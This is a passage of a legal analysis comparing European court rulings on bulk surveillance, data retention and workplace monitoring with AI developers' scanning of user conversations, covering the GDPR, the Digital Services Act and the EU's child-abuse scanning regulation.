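The outright dissents concerned intelligence that Britain receives from abroad. Five of the seventeen judges thought that requests for it also needed independent approval. Pinto de Albuquerque gave the example of two Londoners whose Twitter messages pass through an American server. GCHQ needs independent authorisation to intercept a message as it leaves Britain, but not to receive a copy from the American National Security Agency, which takes the same message at the other end of the cable. A similar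 gap could arise if an AI company gave police a conversation that they would have needed permission to intercept.

### Has procedure replaced proportionality?

Duroy and Scheinin (2026) argue in *National Security as Exception* that human rights law requires a judge to check that a measure leaves the essence of the right intact and then to work through the proportionality test step by step. They say the court no longer does this essential part of its job in bulk interception cases, and instead mainly checks whether the state has the right procedures. In their view, the court now treats national security in practice as an exemption from the right to privacy, when it should be one possible reason for limiting that right.

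In the school-bag example, this would mean checking that someone other than the head had approved the searches, that staff kept records and that parents could complain, but not whether six stolen phones justified searching eight hundred bags.

Duroy and Scheinin cite SURVEILLE, an EU-funded research project that Scheinin coordinated. In 2015 its experts rated mass surveillance as at best moderately useful for detecting threats and extremely intrusive. Duroy and Scheinin also suspect the court of a double standard. They think it now trusts Western governments, which have repeatedly attacked its legitimacy, more readily than it trusts Russia, Turkey or Hungary.

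Supporters of the court's approach can point out that judges in Strasbourg do not see the secret evidence, so they cannot tell how many plots GCHQ found through a particular cable. They can still insist that someone independent, with access to the files, decides whether tapping it is worthwhile. On this view, the court has delegated the proportionality test to national bodies. Norway, which also intervened, urged the judges to avoid absolute requirements because agencies have to keep up with rapidly changing technology. The procedural test also constrains governments to some degree. Britain failed it despite having an inspector and a tribunal that the court praised, and Sweden changed its law.

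This defence explains why the court requires independent bodies, but not why the court weighed so little itself. The reviewer's finding that nothing else could replace bulk interception bears on whether it is necessary. But the court moved from the importance of bulk interception to the safeguards without deciding whether the benefit justifies capturing so many innocent people's messages. The critics are right about that omission, although their evidence that mass surveillance rarely helps comes largely from a project one of them led.

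### The limit in *Podchasov*

In February 2024 the court limited what safeguards can justify. *Podchasov v. Russia* concerned a law that required messaging services to store the content of all users' messages for six months and records of their communications for a year, and to give the security services the means to decrypt messages. In 2017 the security service ordered Telegram, a messaging app, to help it read the encrypted chats of six terrorism suspects. Telegram refused, saying it could comply only by weakening encryption for everyone. Podchasov, a Telegram user who was not one of the suspects, challenged the law.

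The chats used end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient held the keys and the company could not read the messages. The court accepted that weakening this encryption for six people would leave all the app's users less protected, including against criminals. It found that the combination of storing everyone's messages, giving the security services direct access without adequate safeguards, and requiring decryption could not be necessary in a democratic society. It added that a law giving the authorities general access to the content of communications without sufficient safeguards impairs the very essence of the right to private life.

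Duroy and Scheinin welcome the judgment because the court recognised a core of privacy that even national security cannot override. But they warn that it could remain an isolated ruling against an unpopular government unless the court applies the same principle to a Western European state. The wording is also open to dispute because the court condemned general access "without sufficient safeguards", and a government with better procedures would say the limit does not apply to it.

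An AI developer does not need to break encryption in the same way. Its model has to process the text in readable form to answer, so encryption usually has no third party to keep out. The court's objection to compulsory storage of everyone's messages for the authorities' use applies more easily to AI developers.

### Setting the stages beside an AI company's pipeline

| Stage | Intelligence agency | AI developer | Match |
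|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Copies traffic from selected cables | Receives every message in order to answer it, and may store it | Weak |
| Automated search | Applies selectors | Runs classifiers on all or nearly all conversations | Close in function, but classifiers analyse more |
| Human examination | An analyst opens matching messages | A reviewer reads flagged conversations and their context | Very close |
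| Retention and use | Keeps material, writes reports, shares intelligence | Keeps flagged material, restricts accounts, sometimes tells the police | Partial |

The comparison is weakest at the first stage because a chatbot user sends the message to the developer, whereas the student in Leeds did not send the email to GCHQ. The developer still chooses whether to keep the message after answering. The British government told the court that GCHQ deleted messages within days at most if its searches did not select them, although it could keep records of who contacted whom for several months. Google keeps logs of every prompt sent to certain advanced models for 30 days, so it holds the content of unflagged conversations for longer than the government said GCHQ did. If a state held such logs, encrypting them would not take them outside Article 8, because the court treats storing data as an interference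 even when only a few people with the right software can interpret it.

At the second stage, a computer looking for an email address can ignore the rest of the message, but a classifier has to process the content of innocent conversations too, because it must assess what each user is asking for. The list of harms that the classifiers look for, such as fraud or weapons, is the nearest equivalent to a category of selectors. Anthropic's stricter filters for repeat offenders are closer to a strong selector, since they single out particular users. If the British ruling applied, someone other than the employee proposing the stricter filters would have to approve them first.

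The third stage most closely resembles OpenAI's review. In both cases, software selects a small share of the material, and a stranger reads it to decide what the writer meant. OpenAI's reviewers also look at the context, so one flag can lead them to read much more than one exchange.

The consequences differ at the fourth stage. Britain generally barred prosecutors from using intercepted material in court. A developer can itself suspend the user, and its report to the police may start a criminal investigation. But someone who loses an account will notice and can appeal, while most people whose messages an intelligence agency reads never find out.

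The purposes also differ. The European Court of Human Rights allowed bulk interception so that states could defend their security and other vital interests against grave threats from abroad. Some of the misuse AI developers look for, such as help with building a biological weapon, might meet that description, but most of it, including phishing emails, would not.

### Two starting points

Under the case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union, a state may not have everyone's data kept or analysed unless one of a few exceptions applies, and better oversight cannot make an overly broad measure lawful. The European Court of Human Rights permits bulk interception in principle, at least for national security, and examines how well the state controls it.

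If a government ordered AI companies to scan every conversation for signs of fraud, the EU's Court of Justice would very probably reject the law, because it allows blanket automated analysis, even of traffic and location data, only in response to threats to national security. How the European Court of Human Rights would rule is harder to predict. It accepted serious crime as one of the grounds for bulk interception in British law, but its reasons for allowing the practice mostly concern foreign threats and unknown enemies.

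If the order covered only plans for terrorist attacks, the two courts would be more likely to disagree. The order would have to meet the EU Court of Justice's conditions for national-security measures, including a time limit. Even then, the companies' opponents could argue that general access to content damages the essence of privacy. The European Court of Human Rights could accept a permanent programme with renewable warrants if an independent body approved the kinds of classifier in advance and others supervised their use.

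The European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice have moved somewhat closer together. Duroy and Scheinin see the Court of Justice's recent exceptions for national security as a step towards the European Court of Human Rights' position, and regret it. In *Podchasov*, the European Court of Human Rights moved towards the Court of Justice by treating some general access to content as a violation of the essence of the right to private life. Neither court accepts that records of communications are necessarily less revealing than their content.

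A developer that followed the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg would have to look for ways to scan fewer conversations, perhaps by concentrating on particular models or accounts. Under the approach of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, it could continue to scan them all, but the controls would have to get stricter as conversations passed from software to human reviewers and then to the police. Current practice is closer to the Strasbourg approach in that companies scan nearly everything and people read only a small part. However, developers generally decide for themselves which harms their classifiers look for and when a reviewer may open a conversation. Britain lost its case in Strasbourg partly because a government minister, rather than an independent body, approved the government's surveillance.

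## Whether rules made for governments bind private AI developers

The judgments on data retention and bulk interception all concerned measures that a state took or ordered. Applying them to a company that scans conversations for its own reasons requires an argument by analogy and a law that gives the analogy some legal force.

### The analogy

1. Scanning everyone's communications without suspicion is a serious interference with privacy.
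2. AI developers scan all or nearly all of their users' conversations without suspicion.
3. The interference is just as serious when a company is responsible for it as when a state is.
4. AI developers should therefore observe the same limits as states.

European courts only partly support the claim that such scanning is always a serious intrusion. The EU's Court of Justice takes that view, but the European Court of Human Rights considers the intrusion small at first and more serious as an agency selects and reads messages. A handbook from the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the human rights court, says people need stronger safeguards when software processes their data, especially if the police use the results. The claim is therefore sound for a company that stores every conversation for 30 days, but less certain for one whose classifier scores a message and keeps nothing.

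Developers confirm in their own policies that they scan user conversations in bulk. However, they already have to process this text to answer users, so scanning it for misuse is a second use.

Most of the disagreement is about whether it matters who does the scanning.

### What makes a company different

Privacy rights developed mainly as a defence against governments, which can search homes and lock people up. A chatbot company cannot jail anyone and can usually do no worse than close an account. Weaker safeguards may therefore be enough when a false positive leads to a lost subscription rather than a night in a cell.

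A company cannot imprison its users, but it can report them to authorities who can. OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data with government authorities and "industry peers" if it determines, "in our sole discretion", that someone has violated its terms, its policies or the law. The objection that companies lack the power to imprison is therefore strong when a developer only warns users or blocks answers, but weak when conversations reach the police.

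Another objection is that users accept the terms and can leave, while nobody can opt out of GCHQ. In practice, someone who leaves ChatGPT for Claude or Gemini moves to another company that monitors conversations. People with a powerful enough computer can avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model at home, where no developer sees the conversation. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million. Running a model at home is a real alternative for a programmer, but not for most of them. Some people also use whichever chatbot their employer or school has chosen.

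Accepting the terms of service is weak consent to monitoring. Under the GDPR, consent must be informed and freely given, and people must be able to withdraw it. ChatGPT users cannot keep their accounts without accepting the monitoring. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that users can validly consent to a dominant company's use of their data, but that its dominance is an important reason to doubt whether they chose freely.

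Users may also not know what they are accepting. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, points out that under a 2025 Court of Justice ruling, the company that collects the data must tell people. Someone can see that OpenAI monitors "any Content" without realizing that a contractor may read it. A user who asks for advice about a sister's eating disorder also cannot consent on the sister's behalf.

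A stronger objection to the analogy is that the developer's model is a party to the conversation. A wiretapper listens to other people's conversations and a phone company carries them, but a chatbot user writes to the model itself, and the recipient of a letter is allowed to read it.

However, receiving a message does not settle what a company may do with it. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem to get treatment would be surprised to find the hospital's security staff discussing it. Similarly, a user expects the model to process a message but may not expect a reviewer to read it.

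The company is also sometimes a carrier of messages between people. OpenAI lets users of some services message each other, and treats those messages as content it may monitor. If a user connects an AI agent to an email account, the agent can read emails from people who have never used a chatbot. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, warned in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that these people "are likely to have no knowledge" of the agent.

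Developers can also argue that they are responsible for what their models do. A language model might write an entire phishing email, whereas a phone company does not help its callers write one. European law gives companies that host other people's content some protection from liability, known as safe harbour. The Next Web argues that treating a chatbot as such a platform would have implied that its answers are third-party material. If the answers are the developer's own, the developer has good reason to check them.

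A developer's responsibility for harm its model helps cause justifies stopping a phishing email and perhaps keeping a record of the request. But if someone asks for help with a cover letter and mentions having once shoplifted, the model has done nothing the developer must answer for, so the developer would need another justification for searching the conversation for crimes or keeping it.

These objections justify giving developers more freedom than a state to check conversations as the model answers them. They are a much weaker justification for long storage, human reading and reports to the police, because these expose users to much the same risks whoever does the scanning.

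### When a state must protect people from a company

Nobody can sue OpenAI in the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints only against states. But a state can violate the European Convention on Human Rights by failing to protect people from each other. Lawyers call this duty to protect a positive obligation.

The leading case on workplace monitoring is the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company told an employee to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions, and banned personal use of its equipment. From 5 to 13 July 2007, it recorded everything he wrote. When the employee told his managers he had used the account only for work, they showed him 45 pages of messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. The company dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

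The Grand Chamber held that monitoring by a private employer is not "interference" by a public authority. It still found a violation, because the Romanian courts had not properly weighed Bărbulescu's privacy against the company's interests. It said that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". It listed six factors that national authorities should consider and required that employees have access to a judge.

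| What the court requires authorities to look at | How a consumer chatbot compares |
|---|---|
| Whether the person had clear notice before the monitoring began | Policies announce it in advance, in broad terms |
| How far it goes: content or only the flow of messages, all or some, for how long, and how many people see the results | Content, nearly all conversations, no end date; people read a small part |
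| Whether there are legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for content | Serious reasons in general, but none specific to most users |
| Whether a less intrusive method would have worked | Depends on the product; some business customers get scanning without storage |
| What happens to the person, and whether the company used the results for the stated aim | Anything from a warning to a police report |
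| Whether there are safeguards, especially against reading content without notice | Mostly internal rules, which the company writes |
| Whether a judge can review all this | Yes in principle, if the user learns enough to complain |

The weakness in the reasons given for monitoring is the most awkward for developers. A Romanian court had mentioned possible damage to the company's computers, legal liability and leaks of trade secrets. The European Court of Human Rights called these reasons theoretical, since nobody suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of these risks. A chatbot user who has never triggered a flag could make the same argument against a developer's monitoring. The developer would reply that other users do try to commit fraud with its model, and that it cannot tell who they are without looking.

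The judgment does not automatically apply to chatbots. The court stressed that employees are legally subordinate to their employers, whereas an adult chatting at home is not in that position, and it gave states wide discretion over how to regulate workplace monitoring. But an employer has some claim to control the use of its own equipment during working hours, and people may tell a chatbot more than they would put in a work account. A court would probably consider similar factors for chatbots but might reach a different result.

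European governments have already accepted that they have duties regarding private AI developers. The European Court of Human Rights' *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers recommended in 2020 that states use regulation to make companies that build or run algorithmic systems respect human rights. The recommendation is not binding.

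A state's duty to protect people can also count against privacy. *K.U. v. Finland* (European Court of Human Rights, 2008) concerned an advertisement that someone placed on a dating site in 1999 in the name of a 12-year-old boy. It described his appearance, linked to his picture and said he was looking for an intimate relationship with a boy his age or older. A man wrote to him offering to meet. The internet provider refused to tell the police who had placed the advertisement, and the Finnish courts found no law that let them order it to do so.

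The judges held that Finland had failed to protect the boy. They said that users must have a guarantee of confidentiality, but that this guarantee "must yield on occasion" to other aims, such as preventing crime.

*K.U.* supports a law that lets a judge order a chatbot company to identify the user behind a particular crime, but it does not support scanning millions of people's conversations to find out whether a crime has occurred. A developer could cite the judgment to show that a privacy rule can itself violate someone's rights if it shields an abuser. But the police in that case already knew of an offence and needed one name. The court did not ask Finland to have the provider search everyone's messages, and it said that police powers must respect guarantees that offenders can rely on too.

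### What the GDPR demands

The GDPR binds companies directly, and the Court of Justice interprets it in light of the Charter. It is therefore the most direct way for the court's privacy judgments to affect AI developers. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for European users' data.

OpenAI cites legal obligations, legitimate interests and "vital interests", a ground meant for protecting someone's life. Its example of vital interests is safety alerts about teenagers.

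The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) sets out the three parts of a legitimate-interests assessment. The company must have a legitimate interest, either its own or someone else's. The processing must be necessary for that interest, and the company must balance the interest against the rights of the people affected, particularly if they are children.

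Keeping criminals from using a product for fraud easily qualifies as a legitimate interest under the GDPR. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. The DSA, or Digital Services Act, is the EU's law on online services. According to DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, the draft treats legitimate interests as the most appropriate legal basis when a service voluntarily looks for illegal content. Developers also forbid some legal uses, which the draft does not address.

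In the Meta case, the Court of Justice said that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing information with law enforcement to prevent or prosecute crime, because that is unrelated to its business. It may do so where a law obliges it to. A developer can argue that stopping its own model from helping a criminal is different, since the model's safety is part of its business. That argument is much weaker if the developer scans for crimes in which the model played no part.

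**Necessity.** A developer can fairly argue that software must check every message to find the ones that ask for malware. This justifies a quick automated check more than it justifies storing every message, if a system that kept only the flagged messages would catch nearly as much misuse.

In weighing a developer's interests against those of its users, a regulator could draw on what the retention judgments said about how much stored records reveal, and would also ask what users reasonably expect. OpenAI's policy recognises users' right to object to processing based on legitimate interests. Under the GDPR, the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the user's interests. Developers will presumably claim such grounds for safety monitoring, since users committing fraud would be among the first to object.

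Sensitive data is probably the weakest point in the developers' legal position. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of data that reveal, for example, people's health, sex life, religion or political opinions, unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions do not include legitimate interests, and they include vital interests only for people who cannot give consent, such as an unconscious patient. People ask chatbots about their health and their marriages every day, and a classifier cannot skip those messages without first processing them. In the Meta case, the court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

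A developer might rely on the exception for substantial public interest, but the exception needs a basis in EU or national law. The European Data Protection Board did not address sensitive data in training sets or automated decisions in its December 2024 general opinion on AI models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

The principle of data minimisation requires a company to use no more personal data than its purpose needs. *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, confirms that the GDPR's basic principles apply to voluntary searches for illegal content. For a chatbot, minimisation might mean that the classifier passes on a score and the relevant exchange, and that a reviewer needs a reason to open the rest of the account. This conflicts with the companies' practice of reading more context to avoid mistakes, and a regulator would have to decide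 how much is enough.

The GDPR also restricts decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The law firm Reed Smith lists automated decisions among the issues that the European Data Protection Board's draft raises for companies that search for illegal content. A single blocked answer is probably too minor to count, but an automatic ban that also locks someone out of their email probably would. Adding a human reviewer may not be enough to avoid the restriction. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is already an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it when deciding whether to do business with someone. By the same logic, a ban would still be an automated decision if the reviewer approved whatever the classifier recommended.

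Under the GDPR, a company must assess the impact of data processing in advance when it is likely to put people's rights at high risk. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB adopts guidelines on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), this duty applies to high-risk situations such as voluntary investigations. Bulk monitoring of intimate conversations seems an obvious case. But companies do not have to publish their assessments, so users generally cannot see how a developer has weighed their privacy.

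Regulators have so far focused on how companies train chatbots. Italy's privacy authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for several breaches of the GDPR. Chiara (2025) discusses the decision mainly in terms of transparency and the legal basis for training. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, according to AI CERTs. In May 2026, Canadian privacy authorities concluded that the initial development of ChatGPT had broken federal and provincial law (OIPC of Alberta, *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report*, 2026).

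On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission said it had persuaded several companies to drop plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. It called such training a serious intrusion that breaches the GDPR. The statement was about training, and a company has a better reason to look for bomb-making requests than to improve its product with other people's emails. But the regulator was worried about people who had never chosen to use the agent, and that worry also applies to safety scanning.

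### Messaging service, host or search engine?

Two other EU laws might protect conversations more specifically, depending on what kind of service a chatbot is.

The ePrivacy Directive, which featured in the retention cases, forbids anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise monitoring communications without consent, with some exceptions. It covers electronic communications services. According to the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019), a new telecoms code was to extend that term from December 2020 to "interpersonal communications services" such as messaging apps and email. The code defines these as services that let a limited number of people exchange information directly, with the sender choosing who receives it.

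The ePrivacy Directive's confidentiality rule almost certainly does not cover a conversation with a chatbot, because only one person takes part. It might cover messages that ChatGPT users send to each other, unless messaging is only a minor feature of the service. The ePrivacy rules protect a woman who tells a friend on WhatsApp that she is pregnant, but if she tells ChatGPT, she has only the GDPR's protection. The ePrivacy rules are strict enough that the EU needed a special law to let messaging companies scan for child abuse material.

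The Digital Services Act covers "intermediary services", which transmit other people's information, store it temporarily to speed up transmission, or host it at a user's request. Experts disagree about whether chatbots fit this definition. Joan Barata, a visiting law professor in Porto, told Tech Policy Press in 2025 that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of these categories. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is a host because it stores what users type and the custom versions they create.

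The European Commission chose a narrower solution on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine because it can search the web. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that no AI chatbot had received this status before.

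It is unclear whether the decision covers ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that it does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that the Commission earlier designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. They think the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Other chatbots may also be designated, since the Commission looked at what the service does rather than what it is called, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. A spokesperson had earlier told Reuters that the Commission would classify language models "case-by-case", according to TechRepublic's *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act*.

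The classification matters because Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bars authorities from imposing a general obligation on intermediary services to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. If chatbot conversations fall under the act, a member state cannot order the developer to scan all of them for crime. If they fall outside it, opponents of such an order would have to rely on the Charter and the case law on retention.

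Article 8 does not stop a company from scanning everyone on its own initiative. Article 7 encourages voluntary scanning, because a service does not lose its safe harbour merely for investigating illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. The act therefore protects developers from government demands for general monitoring, but users who object to voluntary monitoring must rely on the GDPR. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), discussing the regulators' draft guidance, writes that the act gives companies no "free pass" to process personal data.

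### When a company acts for the state

The distinction between voluntary and compulsory scanning no longer holds if a government prompts the company's choice. The clearest case is a legal order, as in the retention cases, where companies retained the data but the Court of Justice limited what states could require of them.

A private act can also count as the state's if the police help with it. In *A. v. France* (1993), a man told a French police chief that a woman had hired him to commit a murder, and offered to phone her and record the call. The chief lent him an office, a telephone and a tape recorder. The European Court of Human Rights held that this was a "crucial contribution" and that the state had interfered with the woman's privacy. The man was a party to the call he recorded, so the fact that a developer is a party to its users' conversations would not protect the police in a similar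 case.

Detectives who gave a developer a list of phrases to search for, or asked it to watch a particular account without a court order, would be in much the same position as the police chief. A company that finds a threat under its own rules and reports it is not acting for the state merely because the police welcome the report. American courts make a similar distinction under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. They commonly ask whether the authorities knew of and went along with the search, and whether the company had its own reasons for it.

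The Council of Europe handbook confirms that even when a developer voluntarily gives a conversation to the police, the state's own responsibility begins once the police store it or pass it on.

Government pressure is harder to judge when it comes through liability. In 2022 the Court of Justice considered an EU copyright law that made video platforms responsible for pirated uploads unless they had done their best to prevent them. The law did not mention automatic filters, but the largest platforms had no other practical way to comply. The court therefore attributed the resulting limit on users' freedom of expression to the EU legislature, but upheld the law because the law had enough safeguards.

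ChatGPT may soon raise the same issue. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that its service poses to public security, minors and users' wellbeing, among other things. It could be fined up to 6% of its global turnover, according to Burges Salmon. OpenAI still decides whether to scan conversations if the Commission accepts several ways of reducing these risks. But if the Commission accepted only the scanning of every conversation, OpenAI would have no real choice, and the Commission would probably breach Article 8, at least for the parts of ChatGPT that the act covers.

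## Scanning private messages for child abuse material as a legal precedent

The EU has already written rules for companies that choose to scan everyone's private messages. Some webmail and messaging companies were already searching their services for child sexual abuse material when the ePrivacy Directive's confidentiality rule began to apply to them in December 2020. The rule made no exception for such searches, so lawmakers adopted a temporary law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2021), that let the searches continue.

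In the preamble to the EU law on voluntary scanning, lawmakers accepted that the practice interferes with every user's privacy, even though its aim is legitimate. They added that companies could not justify scanning merely because they were already doing it when the rules changed. The EU legislature, at least, thinks a company can interfere with privacy rights even when it is not acting for a state. AI developers can reply that their model is a party to the conversation, unlike a messaging company's software.

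### What a company had to do

The regulation suspended the ePrivacy Directive's protection of messages and traffic data only so that companies could find, report and remove child sexual abuse material, and find and report grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. It did not allow companies to scan audio. It also did not give them a legal basis under the GDPR, so each had to find its own. Google, for example, relied on legitimate interests and vital interests, while Microsoft said it was performing a task in the public interest.

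Before using a scanning tool, a company had to assess the tool's impact on people's rights and consult a data protection regulator. The GDPR normally requires that consultation only when an assessment points to a high risk that the company has not reduced. No court or other independent body had to authorise the scanning.

The tools had to be the least intrusive available and make as few errors as possible. A tool that scanned text could look only for patterns pointing to abuse, and must not be "able to deduce the substance of the content". To detect grooming, it had to rely on objective signs, such as an age gap and the likely presence of a child.

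If the software flagged a new image or a conversation, a person had to confirm the suspicion before the company reported it, but known images did not need this check. The company could keep flagged material for at most 12 months, and only for listed purposes such as reporting it or handling an appeal. According to the preamble, the company should delete the data immediately if a scan found nothing.

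Companies also had to tell users about the scanning, hear complaints, and inform anyone they penalised that they could go to a regulator or a court. Each year they had to publish the number of cases they found and the error rate of each technology.

### What the companies reported

The European Commission has twice reviewed how this worked. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo sent data on 2023 and 2024 for its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). Meta found by far the most, with 3.6 million items involving EU users in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024. LinkedIn checked more than 22 million images and 2 million videos from the EU in 2024 and found one illegal image. Microsoft identified about 26,000 of the 9.6 billion items it checked worldwide that year, or roughly one in 370,000.

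All five companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that forwards them to police. The number of NCMEC reports concerning the EU fell from 1.5 million in 2022 to about 950,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes a worldwide fall in reports partly to messaging services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for abuse material.

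The error rates are mostly low, but the companies did not measure the same thing.

| Company | Error rate, 2023 | Error rate, 2024 | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Matches with known images that human reviewers rejected |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, out of all items it acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Grooming flags on which moderators took no action |
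| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Penalties reversed, out of appeals against penalties |
| Microsoft | None given | None given | Said it had too little data |

Google's figure is more informative about image matching, because people checked what the software had flagged. Meta counted only the mistakes that users successfully appealed, so its true error rate may be higher. In 2023, users appealed about 254,500 items and Meta restored roughly 11,600 of them, about one in 22.

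National governments were supposed to report what the scanning achieved, but Portugal sent nothing. Germany counted 19,344 child victims in 2024, but its figures include cases unrelated to the internet. Austria received 18,276 reports in 2024 and identified six children on the basis of reports from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). In Denmark, 10,918 reports led police to open 2,097 cases.

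The Commission concluded that the data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the law was proportionate, but said there were "no indications" that it was disproportionate. It also rejected any test based on the number of children rescued, because abuse does so much damage to each child. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, objects to the Commission's use of this gap in the evidence. His *Chat control evaluation report* argues that lawmakers cannot make an exception to fundamental rights permanent on the basis of a report like the Commission's.

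Breyer is right about the burden of proof, because the Charter requires whoever limits a right to justify the limit. Missing data therefore cannot count in favour of scanning, but they do not show that scanning fails either, and the benefit to six children in one small country is real.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) had already shown the same problem. Twitter, now X, reported suspending more than 2.3 million accounts in 2022, but it was unclear whether that figure covered the EU or the whole world. Two years later, the companies gave the Commission no information on whether they had chosen the least intrusive technology or carried out the impact assessments and consultations. The Commission therefore could not tell whether any company had followed these safeguards, which were among the law's main ones.

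### Known images and the meaning of text

Companies find known images by hash-matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with the fingerprints of images that specialists have already verified as illegal. Checking a holiday photo this way shows only that it is not on the list. The European Commission cites a test-based estimate that PhotoDNA, the most widely used matching tool, produces at most one false positive in 50 billion.

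Detecting new images requires a classifier that assesses what a picture shows. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, says its classifier can reach 99% precision, which means that one flag in a hundred is wrong. The Commission equates this with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but a false-positive rate is the share of innocent pictures that the classifier flags, which nobody can calculate from precision alone. A picture can also look criminal to someone who does not know why it was taken. The European Pirate Party's *AI Chat Scanning and the Battle for Digital Privacy in Europe* (2026) mentions parents whom Google reported after they photographed their toddlers to get medical advice.

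Text tools rate a conversation on several characteristics and combine the ratings into a probability that it is grooming. The company decides how high the probability must be before a moderator reviews it. A lower threshold catches more abusers but exposes more innocent conversations to moderators. Yubo's moderators confirmed an average of 87% of its grooming flags, but Yubo was the only one of the five companies to report on grooming. None of the companies in the 2023 review had supplied data on detecting grooming through text.

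The law requires that tools for detecting grooming be unable to deduce the substance of a conversation, and the Commission says they meet this requirement. But one of the text tools it lists, from a company called Hive, can "interpret full sentences with linguistic subtleties". It is hard to see how software could do that without processing what the sentences mean.

Scanning for AI misuse mostly resembles the tools that scan text. OpenAI's hash-matching of uploaded files works much like PhotoDNA, but no database could hold every way of asking for malware, so classifiers have to infer what a user means. Anthropic's hierarchical summarization records the substance of a conversation. A messaging company could not have used that technique on private messages under the 2021 regulation.

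The very low error rates for image matching therefore do not show how often AI developers flag innocent users. Yubo's error rate of 13% to 20% comes from a more similar task, but it covers only one app's search for one kind of abuse, so it cannot be used to predict how well a classifier recognises fraud or a planned attack.

### The proposal for compulsory scanning

The 2021 regulation permitted scanning but did not require it. In May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law that would make it mandatory. As summarised in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the law aims to make hosting and messaging companies detect and report abuse material and grooming, and a new EU agency would help carry it out.

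Under the Commission's plan, a company would first assess how offenders might use its service and try to reduce the risk. If a significant risk remained, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order. The order would make the company scan for known or new images for up to two years, or for grooming for up to one year.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, responded in July 2022 with Joint Opinion 4/2022. They applied the Schrems ruling against generalised access to the content of communications. They thought the conditions for an order were so vague that orders could lead in practice to general and indiscriminate scanning of almost everyone's communications. They were more critical of searches for new images and grooming than of matching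 known images, because the technology for those searches makes more mistakes and is more intrusive. They wanted lawmakers to remove grooming detection from the proposal.

The Council's Legal Service, which advises the national governments, reached a similar conclusion in an opinion of April 2023 that later leaked. It relied heavily on the 2020 judgment in which the Court of Justice allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only to meet a serious threat to national security. The lawyers thought the Court was unlikely to accept automated analysis of content to fight crime, because child abuse, though a grave crime, is not a threat to national security, and content deserves at least as much protection as traffic data. They also thought that limiting an order to one service would not make it targeted, because the company would still scan everyone who used that service,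 whether or not they had any link to an offence. They advised that an order should cover only people whom there were reasonable grounds to connect with child sexual abuse if it was to survive in court.

The Commission answered that the orders were targeted, because each would apply to one service for a limited time, and only after evidence of a significant risk and independent approval. Supporters can also cite the Court's 2020 judgment in their favour, since it recognised that states may have a duty to act effectively against crimes against children. They can add that scanning, unlike data retention, does not have to leave a record of innocent people's messages.

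That last point is a good reason to prefer scanning to storage, but it does not answer the Legal Service's objection, because the Court's 2020 limit applied to the automated analysis itself. Independent approval does not answer it either if the approved measure still covers everyone. But an order would improve on the voluntary system by requiring someone outside the company to decide that the scanning was justified.

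ECLAG, a coalition of child-protection groups, emphasises the scale of the harm. Its *Briefing note on the proposed Regulation combating child sexual abuse* (2025) counts more than 20 million reports and 63 million images and videos worldwide in 2024, and says one in five children in Europe experiences sexual violence or abuse. The scale of the harm explains why governments want to act, but it does not resolve the objection that an order would cover everybody.

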